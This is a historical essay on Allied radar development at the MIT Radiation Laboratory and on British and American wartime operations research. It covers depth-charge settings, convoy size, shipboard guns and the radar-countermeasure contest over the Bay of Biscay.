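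The director, Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester, at first organized the staff by the parts of a radar. Separate groups worked on transmitter tubes, the circuits that fed them pulses, antennas, receivers and displays, and another group put the parts together. After Pearl Harbor he estimated that he would need about 3,000 people, six times as many as he had, to cover engineering, installation and training as well as research. The staff argued for three months about how to organize them. Bowen wanted three independent laboratories, for air, ground and ship radar, each designing its own parts. The component groups wanted to stay together, but they also valued the practical problems that people building whole sets brought them.

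DuBridge's compromise, adopted in March 1942, used both component groups and system groups. The component groups developed parts for the whole laboratory, and the system groups combined those parts into radar sets for particular uses, such as bombing or aiming guns. The arrangement caused friction, but the system groups did not have to design a new receiver for every aircraft, and the component groups learned what failed in use. A steering committee of division heads met weekly to set priorities.

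Those priorities could change quickly. In July 1941 a new British liaison officer asked the laboratory to put anti-submarine radar ahead of night-fighter radar, and by the autumn it had at least five anti-submarine projects. But the laboratory usually started work before anyone asked. DuBridge later recalled that the staff tried to foresee needs by following the war, and then often had to work hard to persuade the services that they wanted the result.

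Test flights ran from nearby sites, first a hangar at East Boston Airport and later a larger base at Bedford. By the end of the war the Army and Navy kept 95 aircraft for the laboratory's use. Officers visited constantly, averaging about fifty a day in early 1945.

The staff figures below come mostly from the committee's 1946 report.

| Date | People employed | Stage of the work |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 | First set under construction |
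| End of 1941 | Nearly 500 | Production orders in hand, but no set in combat |
| End of 1942 | 1,700 | Nearly fifty systems under development |
| End of 1943 | 2,700 | Large-scale production and growing work in the field |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | About 100 types of radar in use or nearly ready |

At peak employment, fewer than a third of the laboratory's staff were scientists or engineers. The rest included technicians, mechanics and clerks, and more than a third of all employees were women. Many of the later recruits were young and inexperienced, which left the senior scientists with a lot of administrative work.

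### One part, many sets

Radar sets for different purposes share most of their parts, so an improvement in one part could spread quickly. The magnetron is the clearest example. Early magnetrons tended to jump between frequencies because their cavities could oscillate together in several patterns. In 1941 James Sayers at Birmingham connected alternate cavities with metal straps, which held the tube to one pattern and doubled or tripled its power.

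A radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its transmitter power, so doubling the power adds 19 percent to the range and trebling it adds about 32 percent. That is a modest gain for one set, but British engineers used Sayers's tube in radars for night fighters, sea search and bombing. A receiver that can detect an echo half as strong also increases the range by 19 percent, without any change to the transmitter.

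The laboratory reused antennas and displays in the same way. In 1941 it put one of its aircraft sets, with the map-like display, on the destroyer USS *Semmes*. The Navy was so impressed that it ordered a production version that summer, and this became one of its most widely used ship radars. Later, Luis Alvarez designed a long, narrow antenna for an early-warning radar, with a beam less than a degree wide. The laboratory used the same principle in a 16-foot antenna for bombers, with a beam 0.4 degrees wide.

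The figure of "over 100 systems" is less astonishing given this sharing, because many of the systems were new combinations of familiar parts. Each still took hard engineering to fit into a particular ship or aircraft. The count also includes sets that saw little use or were not quite ready when the war ended.

### From idea to use: LORAN and H2X

LORAN, short for long-range navigation, began with a proposal from Loomis in October 1940. Two radio stations far apart send out synchronized pulses, and a navigator measures the difference between their arrival times. If one pulse arrives 1,000 microseconds before the other, after correcting for any planned delay between the stations, the ship is about 300 kilometres closer to the station that sent it. All the points with this difference in distance lie on a curve called a hyperbola, which the navigator finds on a chart. A second pair of stations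 gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The ship only receives signals, so it does not reveal its position.

A group started work on the LORAN navigation system in January 1941, using fairly high radio frequencies, which do not carry far beyond the horizon. That summer it discovered that lower frequencies, reflected from the upper atmosphere, were steady enough to fix a position more than a thousand miles away, and by September it had redesigned the whole system to use them. A Navy blimp tested a receiver over the Atlantic in June 1942, and four stations began regular service on 1 October, two years after the proposal. The laboratory's engineers supervised further stations in Labrador and Greenland that autumn and winter, then handed the system to the US Coast Guard and the Canadian navy in 1943. By the end of the war LORAN, developed by a navigation group of only 73 people,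 had 70 stations and covered about 30 percent of the Earth's surface.

American airmen had planned to bomb precisely by daylight, but in the winter of 1942–43 the weather over Europe let their heavy bombers operate on only one or two days a month. This unexpected need to bomb through cloud led to the H2X radar. The British already had H2S, a 10-centimetre radar with a rotating antenna under the aircraft. Water looks dark on the display because it reflects the beam away, while buildings look bright because they send back strong echoes, so a crew can make out coastlines and towns.

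The laboratory had been testing 3-centimetre magnetrons since March 1941 and used that wavelength for its own version. With the same dish, the beam was about a third as wide, so the map was sharper. The staff built the first twelve sets by hand and installed them in B-17 bombers at Boston. The crews flew to England in late 1943 and led their first raid, against the docks at Wilhelmshaven, on 3 November. According to Grant and colleagues, the first bomber with a factory-made set followed in January 1944.

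H2X let the Americans bomb much more often. In November 1943 the forecast was never clear enough to bomb Germany by sight, yet the Eighth Air Force attacked German targets nine times. But about half the bombs fell more than two miles from the aiming point. General James Doolittle said he was willing to send a hundred planes to do the work of ten rather than wait for better equipment. He could do that only because American factories were building so many aircraft, so some of the value of H2X came from the Allied advantage in production.

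The laboratory was fastest at producing another system from parts it already understood. LORAN took two years, whereas people before the war had expected a new weapon to take four. Factory-made H2X sets reached England two years and eight months after the 3-centimetre magnetron, and almost four years after Randall and Boot's tube.

### The trouble with factories

At first the laboratory expected to give manufacturers a rough working model and let them produce it. According to Gross and Sampat, this failed because few companies had the equipment or experience to make microwave radar, and those that did were soon overloaded with other war work. The laboratory therefore had to find new manufacturers and teach them almost everything, including how to test and pack the parts. A company that made car locks began supplying waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves inside a radar set.

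A copy of a prototype that looked exact might not perform like the original, because microwave parts are comparable in size to the wavelength and therefore sensitive to small errors. A one-millimetre error is a thirtieth of a 3-centimetre wavelength, but only a fifteen-hundredth of a 1.5-metre wavelength. Parts that a skilled technician had adjusted by hand in Cambridge had to be redesigned before a production line could make them by the thousand.

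Some industrial members of Loomis's committee opposed the laboratory's expansion in early 1942, arguing that the laboratory was intruding on industry's work and was not suited to engineering, a reasonable worry about an organization run by physicists. Loomis replied that the laboratory had to follow its inventions through to use. The committee agreed and set up an office to help move designs into production.

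Manufacturers began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about a radar set and draw up the plans. The laboratory and the manufacturer then built and tested prototypes together before the manufacturer set up its production line. They also met regularly with the Army or Navy to settle specifications, subcontractors and schedules. In the laboratory's later years, the manufacturer's engineers often worked on a project from beginning to end. The electronics company Philco used the laboratory's staff and equipment so fully in 1942 that it brought one set into full production in nine months.

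Nine months was still a long wait in wartime. Military research offices considered their work finished once a device had passed a demonstration, and purchasing offices wanted standard products. To fill the gap, the laboratory and an associated model shop built small numbers of sets by hand, in what they called "crash" production. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Army ordered fifty harbour-watching radars, a huge order for a shop only a few months old, and the shop finished them in 1942. When General Electric could not deliver Alvarez's early-warning radar before 1945, the laboratory built the only five available for use in the war.

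Sets that arrived so early often had faults, and the crews had no manuals or trained mechanics, so the laboratory sent its own people with the sets. In September 1943 it opened a British branch beside the RAF's radar laboratory at Malvern, which grew to about a hundred people. Most of them worked at air bases, where they repaired sets, trained crews and adapted radars to jobs nobody had planned for. The branch opened a second base in Paris after the city's liberation to stay close to the advancing armies.

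By June 1943 the Army and Navy had received nearly 6,000 radars designed by the laboratory and had another 22,000 on order. Factories were making more than 2,000 a month, so the existing orders would take most of a year to fill. Gross and Sampat value the radar that the American military had bought by 1945 at more than $3 billion. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar used in the war, though private companies manufactured most of it.

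The rest came from other designers. Bell Telephone Laboratories, for example, did most of the work on radar for aiming the US Navy's guns. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described his organization as one participant in an effort that also included British laboratories, the American services and many companies. The British, for instance, had supplied the original magnetron, the first priorities and the model for H2X.

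## How did operations research get more out of existing weapons?

A new radar usually took years to reach the front, but a commander could change within months, and sometimes within days, how his forces used the equipment they already had. Operations researchers looked for such changes. Their field grew out of a problem in British air defence before the war. Radar stations could detect bombers, but their reports were too rough for a fighter controller to use directly.

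### From radar reports to interceptions

Each coastal radar station measured an aircraft's distance well but its direction badly, so two stations might report the same bomber in different places. Staff in a "filter room" had to combine these reports into one track for the controllers. In 1938 a small team from the radar laboratory at Bawdsey, led by E. C. Williams, studied how to do this. According to the Air Ministry history, the team plotted numerous test flights and used the tracks to work out each station's errors in direction. It found that the best basic method was "range-cutting", which ignored direction. The plotter took the distance measured by each of two stations and marked the aircraft where the two arcs crossed.

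Another team watched controllers work in the fighter groups' operations rooms. A. P. Rowe, who had taken charge of Bawdsey that year, appears to have coined the term "operational research" for this work. In the summer of 1939 the head of Fighter Command, Hugh Dowding, asked for a permanent team at his headquarters. Putting civilians there was unusual, but only two or three RAF officers understood radar at the time, and the RAF's technical officers were more interested in the equipment than in how it affected the fighting.

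Similar studies were done in the First World War. The physiologist A. V. Hill worked on anti-aircraft gunnery for the British, and Thomas Edison used statistics on U-boats to plan safer movements for merchant ships. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* cites a 1953 judgement that Edison's work had no lasting effect on the US Navy, which had to rediscover his methods. The teams formed from 1939 onward lasted longer because they belonged to the headquarters they advised.

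### Blackett's groups and Morse's

The best-known leader of this work was Patrick Blackett, an experimental physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. In September 1940 he formed a group at Anti-Aircraft Command to study how guns could make better use of radar. Its members included a physiologist, an astronomer and a mathematician. The Naval Submarine League credits this work with cutting the shells fired per aircraft shot down from 20,000 to 4,000, though the gunners would probably have improved anyway as they gained practice and their radar got better.

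In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping and attacked U-boats. The research section there never had more than about 25 members, of whom six were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. When Blackett went to the Admiralty in January 1942 to direct naval operational research, the physicist E. J. Williams (not the Williams of Bawdsey) took over.

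Blackett's 1941 note "Scientists at the Operational Level" helped inspire the US Navy's antisubmarine group under Philip Morse. The Navy gave the group a room full of action reports, but the scientists suspected that many were wrong and got permission to visit the air units. HistoryNet quotes a pilot who told them he "didn't think anyone ever read those damned reports". From then on, the group kept some members at operational bases, where they could question crews soon after a flight, and rotated them through a central office in Washington.

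Morse also explained why antisubmarine crews needed outside help more than most. An infantryman or fighter pilot could learn from repeated combat, if he survived the first few battles. A patrol crew might attack only one submarine in the whole war, so it never learned what worked. Only someone who compared the reports of hundreds of crews could find that out.

### How a study worked

Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, define the subject as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions". Their textbook, which first appeared in classified form just after the war, describes a procedure with roughly five steps:

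1. Collect reports of many similar operations.
2. Choose a measure of effectiveness, the quantity that will show how well the operation does.
3. Find something that the commander controls and that affects this quantity.
4. Change it.
5. Measure again.

The result often depended on which measure the analysts chose. In one patrol region, aircraft found most of their submarines close to shore, but three-quarters of the flying was in that inner zone and less than 1 percent was in the outer zone. The analysts divided contacts by hours flown and found that the outer zone produced about ten times as many contacts per hour. Had the planners looked only at total contacts, they might have sent even more aircraft inshore. After the command moved some patrols outward, the submarines there became more careful and contacts per hour fell, but the rate was still about three times the inshore rate.

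Researchers also had to be careful when drawing conclusions from small numbers. Blackett's 1941 note gives the example of a weapon A that should be 50 percent more effective than a weapon B, but has had only two successes in action to B's four. This record could be due to chance. If A really is 50 percent more effective and the forces use both equally often, each success has a 60 percent chance of being A's, and B will still have at least four of the first six successes about 18 percent of the time.

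British analysts tended to start with data, while American analysts tended to start with theory. According to McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, the British searched the data for regularities and produced a theory later, if at all. Morse's American team asked to think before it read the reports, and spent a week working out a mathematical theory of how to search for a submarine.

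### Depth charges: aiming at the U-boats that could be hit

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater, usually at a depth set in advance. In 1941 Coastal Command's main depth charge weighed 250 pounds and could sink a U-boat only if it exploded within about 15 to 20 feet of it. Crews could not change the depth setting during an attack, so the command had to choose a single depth for all targets.

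Depth charges dropped from aircraft were usually set to explode at 100 to 150 feet, based on how deep the average U-boat would be. The typical U-boat had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when an aircraft arrived overhead. It dived at about 2 feet per second, so it should have been 100 feet down.

A U-boat that had been underwater for 50 seconds was almost impossible to hit. Even at 5 knots it could have travelled about 420 feet in a direction the pilot could not see, so a charge that exploded at the right depth would still probably miss by hundreds of feet. The pilot knew where to aim when the U-boat was still on the surface, but a charge exploding at 100 feet did it little harm because the blast was lethal only between about 80 and 120 feet down.

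E. J. Williams analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. About 1 percent had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5 percent had probably done so, and 15 percent had caused some damage. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had disappeared less than 15 seconds earlier. Williams estimated that such a U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. The charges should therefore be set for U-boats near the surface, even though these were a minority. A charge set to 25 feet is lethal from about 5 to 45 feet down, which is where their hulls were.

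Under the new rules, pilots were also not to attack a U-boat that had been submerged for more than half a minute. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018) and three other published accounts differ widely on how much the results improved.

| Account | Forces | Earlier setting | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse and Kimball | British | 150 feet, later 50 | More than double within a few months |
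| HistoryNet | American | 75 feet | Fivefold, immediately |
| Naval Gazing | British | 100 feet | Sevenfold, from 1 percent of attacks |
| Air Ministry | British | 100 to 150 feet | From 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944 |

The last figure covers much more than the depth setting, since by 1944 aircraft also had a stronger explosive and a better bombsight. Of the other figures, Morse and Kimball's is the most believable, because they gave the lowest number even though they belonged to the profession that took the credit.

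Part of even that gain may come from how the analysts counted. If pilots make 100 attacks, half of them hopeless, and sink two U-boats, their success rate is 2 percent. If they skip the hopeless attacks and still sink two, the rate doubles to 4 percent, although they sink no more U-boats than before. Depth charges set to explode deeper could hardly damage a U-boat on the surface, so the shallow setting must have sunk more of them, but the rate per attack overstates how many more.

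The change also took longer than popular accounts suggest. According to the Air Ministry history, no available fuze would work at less than 100 feet when Williams wrote his report, and one that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. Coastal Command's staff already knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets, and a paper in December 1939 had made the same point. Williams added figures that showed how much the old setting reduced the effectiveness of attacks.

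### Convoys: fewer and larger

By the autumn of 1942, U-boats were sinking ships in the Atlantic faster than Britain could bear. More aircraft would help but might not come in time, so Blackett's naval group looked for something quicker (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, *May 1943*, 2020). While studying how well escorts protected convoys, the group noticed that convoy size seemed to matter.

An attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, so larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. If an attack sinks four ships, a convoy of 40 loses 10 percent and a convoy of 80 loses 5 percent. The raw figures appeared to show that convoy size made no difference because they counted ships sunk, but the Allies needed to know what share of their ships would arrive.

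This would be no help if large convoys suffered more attacks. Weapons and Warfare lists three findings that answered the objection:

- A U-boat was almost as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one.
- Its chance of getting through the escorts depended on how many there were for each mile of the convoy's perimeter.
- Once inside, it sank the same number of ships in either case, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

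The second finding favours large convoys because doubling the number of ships doubles the convoy's area but lengthens its perimeter by only about 41 percent. If two convoys of 40 ships, with six escorts each, combine into one convoy of 80 with twelve, each mile of perimeter has about 41 percent more escorts than before. In practice the gain is larger, because escorts sail some way outside the merchant ships and the line they guard grows even more slowly than the convoy's perimeter.

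If U-boats attack both small convoys once and sink four ships each time, the total loss is eight ships out of 80. A single large convoy is attacked only once and loses four. Its thicker escort screen should reduce the loss further. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter in the US Navy's analysis of the antisubmarine war, reports that in the North Atlantic in 1941–42 each attacking U-boat sank an average of 0.75 ships when a convoy had five to nine escorts, and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. At those rates, the large convoy might lose about two ships.

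The same chapter has the best published test of the first part of the argument. The test covers 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed a dangerous area between July 1942 and March 1943, including those that no U-boat attacked. The last column below is calculated from the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
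| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 percent |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 percent |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 percent |

A ship in the largest convoys was therefore nearly three times as safe as one in the smallest. These convoys all had about the same number of escorts, so the benefit came from size alone. The largest convoys had thinner screens, so by the argument about the perimeter they should have lost more ships per crossing, but they didn't. The numbers may be too small to show the difference. According to the chapter, losses were "fortunately too small" for unquestionable statistical significance.

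It also gives a reason why the losses stayed level. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could pass through only three or four columns of ships, so adding columns beyond those did not put more ships in its path.

Larger convoys were harder to turn, and signals passed more slowly between their ships. They also crowded the ports and made ships wait longer for the next sailing. If a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and larger convoys add 5 days in port, it carries about 17 percent less cargo over time. The change was worth making only where U-boats threatened to sink a comparable share.

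The recommendation also contradicted the Royal Navy's doctrine. According to McCue, Blackett asked himself which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic before he would make it final. The Admiralty accepted the recommendation, and losses in convoy fell sharply. Morse and Kimball write that the improvement was much greater than the analysts had predicted, because U-boats suffered such heavy losses attacking the larger convoys that they went elsewhere.

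Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, attribute the Allied success against the U-boats in 1943 to a long accumulation of escorts, weapons, sensors, air cover and training, rather than to any single change. The training included war games in Liverpool, where a naval tactical unit worked out how escorts should respond to U-boats and taught the crews to do it.

Lloyd and colleagues also show that the case for large convoys depended on German tactics. U-boat commanders preferred to slip inside a convoy and pick their targets one by one. Two wartime Royal Navy studies considered a tactic that the Germans never adopted, in which a group of U-boats would stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. A large, dense convoy would then be a better target than a small one. Lloyd and colleagues' computer simulation, calibrated to two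 convoys from the winter of 1942–43, supports the Navy's fear that sinkings would have risen greatly.

### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, aircraft damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put anti-aircraft guns and gunners on some of the ships, but the guns were also needed elsewhere, and officials argued for nearly a year about whether this was a good use of them. The gunners had little training and shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of attacks.

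The guns failed on that measure, but their purpose was to protect the ship, and a pilot under fire might aim badly or drop his bombs from too far away. Analysts therefore compared what happened to the ships. In low-level attacks, Naval Gazing reports, about 25 percent of ships sank when they did not fire and 10 percent when they did. Over 100 attacks, firing would therefore save 15 ships while shooting down only about four aircraft. The results for dive-bombing were similar, and the ships kept their guns.

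Comparing ships that fired their guns with ships that had no gun or did not use it probably overstates the guns' benefit somewhat. A ship caught by surprise would be less likely to fire and less likely to turn away in time, so some of its extra danger had nothing to do with the gun. This bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

A good measure of effectiveness could also show that a device was not worth its cost. Nets hung from booms along a ship's side could stop 85 percent of torpedoes of one common German type and 20 percent of another. Given how often U-boats used each type, and that the nets covered only three-quarters of the ship, they should have given about 44 percent protection. Britain and its allies fitted them to about 590 ships. U-boats torpedoed only 25 of these, ten of which had their nets out, and Morse and Kimball calculate that the nets had saved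 the equivalent of three and a half ships and their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth, so the analysts recommended stopping.

### Why these changes came faster than new hardware

Larger convoys required only new tactics and some practice in using them, whereas a new weapon had to go through every stage from research to mass production before anyone could train with it. The data also existed already, because crews had been writing reports since the start of the war.

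The same scientists also tried to improve the depth charge itself. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal zone grows with the cube of the zone's radius, so a 20 percent larger radius would make a kill about 73 percent more likely. But the radius was hard to increase. According to Lancaster University, the researchers found that the force of the explosion fell off roughly with the square of the distance, so a 20 percent gain in radius needed about 44 percent more explosive force. Better explosives existed, but the Admiralty gave them first to torpedoes and other naval weapons, and aircraft depth charges filled with the new explosive Torpex did not arrive until April 1942. The historian Colin F. Baxter (not the Baxter who wrote OSRD's history) notes that a completely new antisubmarine weapon might have taken two years to perfect.

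Analysts also found a better use for the magnetic airborne detector, which could sense a submerged submarine from an aircraft, but only from about 100 yards away. Crews had searched the North Atlantic with it for thousands of hours without success. When the US Navy used it to patrol the narrow Straits of Gibraltar instead, it led to two sinkings in two months and a third soon afterwards. U-boats then stopped trying to enter the Mediterranean for more than six months.

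Analysts sometimes found that an older weapon worked better than a newer one. American submarines received an electric torpedo that left no trail of bubbles to warn the target, but it ran at 29 knots, compared with 46 for the older steam torpedo. Analysts studied four months of attacks and found that the steam torpedo was more successful against merchant ships. They estimated that if every American submarine had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships, and the change would probably not have saved a single American submarine.

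Operations research worked only if its results reached someone who could act on them. Morse and Kimball describe soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so an analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. This should have raised the flow by half, and on most days the queue disappeared. Many of the soldiers had probably noticed the same thing, but they had no way to tell anyone with the authority to move the tubs.

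### Who found the important problems

Blackett later wrote that in most important cases "the really vital problems were found by the operations research groups themselves". The convoy study supports him, since the Navy had asked about escorts and the researchers raised the question of convoy size themselves.

Operations research helped partly because analysts had time to count results, which staff officers rarely had, and were less attached to existing methods. Commanders asked about the problems they could see, such as guns missing aircraft and patrols finding few submarines far from shore. Counting showed that they were judging the guns by the wrong result and that hardly anyone had patrolled far from shore.

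The scientists also needed to know enough about the fighting to recognize which questions mattered. Air Ministry records show that Blackett wanted his sections inside the headquarters partly because secrecy kept combat records away from the laboratories. In a 1941 note, he recommended joint discussion with officers, who would know things the scientists did not.

Some commanders still thought scientists should answer only the questions they were asked. Air Marshal John Slessor objected when Blackett and Williams used their figures to recommend how many aircraft should hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. He wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts" and that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue judges that the scientists turned out to be more right than wrong. Slessor did not reject the field, and after the war he called operational research "absolutely essential" to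 a modern air force.

### How strong is the evidence?

In most of these studies, analysts compared results before and after a change, or compared ships that happened to differ, while the enemy, the weather and the equipment were also changing. Few were controlled experiments, and no commander randomly assigned convoys to different sizes to compare their losses. Morse and Kimball warn that simple statistics can seriously mislead under uncontrolled conditions. When they compared very different tactics, they treated two options as equal unless the results differed by a factor of about three.

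The same rule applies to their successes. A claim that a change tripled results deserves more trust than a claim that it improved them by 20 percent, because ordinary wartime changes could easily produce the smaller gain. The convoy result is the strongest of the three main cases because it is based on convoys in the same waters over the same months, and physical reasons support it. The depth-charge result has a clear physical explanation, but its size is very uncertain.

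Most accounts also come from the analysts or their admirers. Morse and Kimball wrote partly to win support for the field in peacetime, and Blackett (1953) published his own recollections in *Operational Research*. Later writers sometimes give the analysts too much credit. The Naval Submarine League, for example, credits Blackett and his colleagues with the idea of repainting anti-submarine aircraft so that U-boats would take longer to spot them. According to the Air Ministry history, an RAF group had already asked in the spring of 1941 to paint its black bombers light blue underneath. The scientists encouraged this and helped settle on white.

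The evidence that the analysts were useful is stronger than the evidence that any one idea was theirs alone. Commanders who had no obligation to keep analysts asked for more, and by 1943 the RAF had research sections in Europe, North Africa and the Far East. Some sections arrived too late to do much good. The one in the Middle East reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, when the most intense part of the desert air war was over.

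### The bombing dispute of 1942

The analysts had much less success with the question of how Britain should use its heavy bombers. The dispute began with a memorandum of 30 March 1942 by Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser. *'Area Bombing' gets scientific support* (Cherrett, 2022) describes it as endorsing the "de-housing" of German workers, that is, destroying their homes by bombing. In a minute to Churchill of 6 April, the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, called Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but added that bomber production would have to meet certain conditions first.

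Henry Tizard and Blackett both challenged Cherwell's estimate of what the bombing could achieve. Blackett thought it was 600 percent too high. In a minute to Cherwell of 20 April 1942, Tizard doubted that the policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943. He wrote to Sinclair the same day that he did not disagree with the bombing policy, but that it could succeed only on a much larger scale. Cherwell replied to Tizard on 22 April that even by Tizard's low figures, the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany. The government went ahead with area bombing.

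More accurate calculations could not have settled this dispute. Cherwell's reply shows that he could accept a much lower estimate of the damage and keep his conclusion, because nobody knew how much destruction would make Germany unable or unwilling to fight. Morse and Kimball later advised analysts to leave the effect of bombing on morale out of their figures because it could not be quantified, but morale was central to the case for bombing workers' homes. The RAF also could not try the policy for a month and measure the result, as it could with a depth-charge setting, because the force Cherwell had in mind did not yet exist.

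Analysts could compare the bombers' other uses more easily, because they could measure each one in ships saved. Morse and Kimball estimate that in the last six months of 1942, every 100 flights to protect a threatened convoy saved about 30 ships. The figure fell to about three if aircraft escorted every convoy all the time. Patrols over the Bay of Biscay saved four or five ships per 100 flights, and bombing the U-boats' bases saved only about one. About 1,100 bombing flights deprived the Germans of 15 U-boat-months at sea. Since a U-boat sank about 0.8 ships a month, the raids saved about 12 ships.

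These figures strongly support using more long-range aircraft over the sea, but they do not show what the same aircraft would have achieved over Germany. The choice also involved rivalry between the services, relations with the United States and the morality of bombing cities. McCue concludes that Blackett's analysis made no progress against these factors, and that Britain got something close to the right allocation only because the Americans insisted on how it should use the bombers they supplied.

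## How fast did each side answer the other's inventions?

Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, wrote in 1945 that in the contest of new techniques "the side which countered quickly" had "a decided advantage". He credited operations research with speeding up his side's reactions "in several critical cases". McCue (1990) quotes this claim at the start of *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, a study of the air search for German submarines off western France from 1942 to 1944.

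The Bay suits such a test because U-boats based in France had to cross it to reach the Atlantic, so aircraft from Britain searched the same water month after month while the equipment changed. U-boats ran on batteries underwater and had to surface to recharge them with their diesel engines, and the aircraft tried to catch them while they were on the surface.

### Moves and replies in the Bay

By December 1941 the U-boats surfaced in the Bay of Biscay only at night. British aircraft carried metre-wave radar, but it lost a U-boat in about the last mile of the approach, partly because it could not switch from sending to receiving quickly enough to detect an echo from so close. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh solved this with a searchlight for the final approach. He had started work on it in the autumn of 1940 without official backing, and the RAF preferred a rival light until August 1941. Regular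 night patrols with the Leigh Light began in June 1942.

Only about ten aircraft had the light at first. Even so, sightings from June to September equaled 43 percent of the U-boats' crossings, according to the chapter *Offensive Search* in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946).

The Germans had taken a metre-wave radar from an aircraft that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They answered with Metox, a search receiver hastily adapted from a French model to warn U-boats of radar. The radar pulse travels only one way to reach the receiver, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo returning to the aircraft weakens with the fourth power. The U-boat can therefore detect the aircraft first, provided its receiver covers the right wavelength.

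McCue puts the practical range of the British radar against a surfaced U-boat at 5 miles, and the range at which Metox could detect that radar at 15. An aircraft flying at 150 knots takes about four minutes to cover the 10 miles between, which gives the U-boat ample time to dive. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a US Navy history that draws on decoded German messages, gives Metox a range of only about 6 miles, which would mean less than half a minute's warning.

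Sightings fell to 13 percent of crossings between October 1942 and January 1943. In February the RAF began using 10-centimetre radar, which Metox could not detect, and over the next six months sightings averaged 60 percent of crossings. In June and July they exceeded 100 percent because aircraft sighted some boats more than once.

The table below follows McCue's chronology, with some later dates from the two American accounts.

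| Date | Move | What it answered, and the delay |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Britain begins night patrols with metre-wave radar and the Leigh Light | Night surfacing, standard by December 1941: 6 months |
| July 1942 | Germany fits the first Metox receivers | Night patrols: 1 month, or 6 until the whole force had them |
| February 1943 | Britain introduces 10-centimetre radar | Metox: 7 months |
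| Early 1943 | The German air force recovers a 10-centimetre H2S bombing radar near Rotterdam | The U-boat command took about 6 months to see the connection |
| August 1943 | Germany bans Metox, believing that its own radiation gives boats away | 10-centimetre radar: 6 months, and the wrong answer |
| October 1943 | Germany fields an improved Naxos, a receiver for 10 centimetres | 10-centimetre radar: 8 months, with marginal results |
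| January 1944 | Germany finds a 3-centimetre radar in a bomber lost over Berlin | The Allies had developed it before Naxos appeared |
| April 1944 | Germany has its first really effective 10-centimetre receivers | 10-centimetre radar: 14 months |
| May 1944 | Germany adds an antenna for 3 centimetres | The find in Berlin: 4 months |

The British were able to follow Metox with 10-centimetre radar in seven months because the new radar was already in development. It drew on almost three years of work on the magnetron, and the Allies would have introduced it even if Metox had never existed. Nobody could have invented, developed and manufactured it in seven months, so the interval overstates how quickly the British responded.

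It is also uncertain how much Metox achieved. In their chapter *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, Sternhell and Thorndike compare the Bay with the waters off Trinidad, where aircraft were also hunting U-boats with metre-wave radar. There, from August 1942 to January 1943, aircraft using radar still searched about twice as effectively as those without it, and there was little sign in the figures that search receivers were protecting the boats. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that the Leigh Light had frightened U-boats in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again. If so, Metox helped the U-boats even where it gave them little warning of aircraft.

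### Six months of wrong explanations

At least one U-boat captain identified the new radar within weeks. On 7 March 1943 Werner Hartenstein of U-156 reported very accurate attacks without searchlights and concluded that the enemy had "a new kind of radar" and that Metox was useless. At about the same time, the German air force recovered the H2S set from a bomber near Rotterdam, and its scientists soon worked out what the set could do.

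When the RAF was deciding which units should get 10-centimetre radar first, some people in Britain argued for the anti-submarine patrols, partly because aircraft over the sea were less likely to lose a set to the enemy. They lost the argument, and the Germans captured a set almost immediately.

Yet the U-boat command kept looking for other explanations. Its technicians first supposed that the new radar pulses made a sound too high for an operator to hear, so they added a visual indicator, called the "Magic Eye", to Metox. Some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to be using such signals. The Magic Eye detected them, and for perhaps two months the technicians believed they had solved the problem.

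The Germans next suspected that the Allies were using infrared detectors, because crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft. They painted U-boats to absorb infrared, and the British planted false evidence to encourage the suspicion. According to McCue, some of the paint made the boats easier to find by radar.

The third theory had better evidence. Metox did give off radio waves, and German tests showed that an aircraft could detect them from 30 miles away. A British prisoner then told his interrogators that Allied aircraft were homing on the receiver. In fact, the Allies had looked into this and given it up as impractical. In August Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy and directed the U-boats himself, ordered the boats to stop using Metox. The command told captains to remove an essential part and lock it away. The replacement sets radiated less, but they could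 not give useful warning of 10-centimetre radar either.

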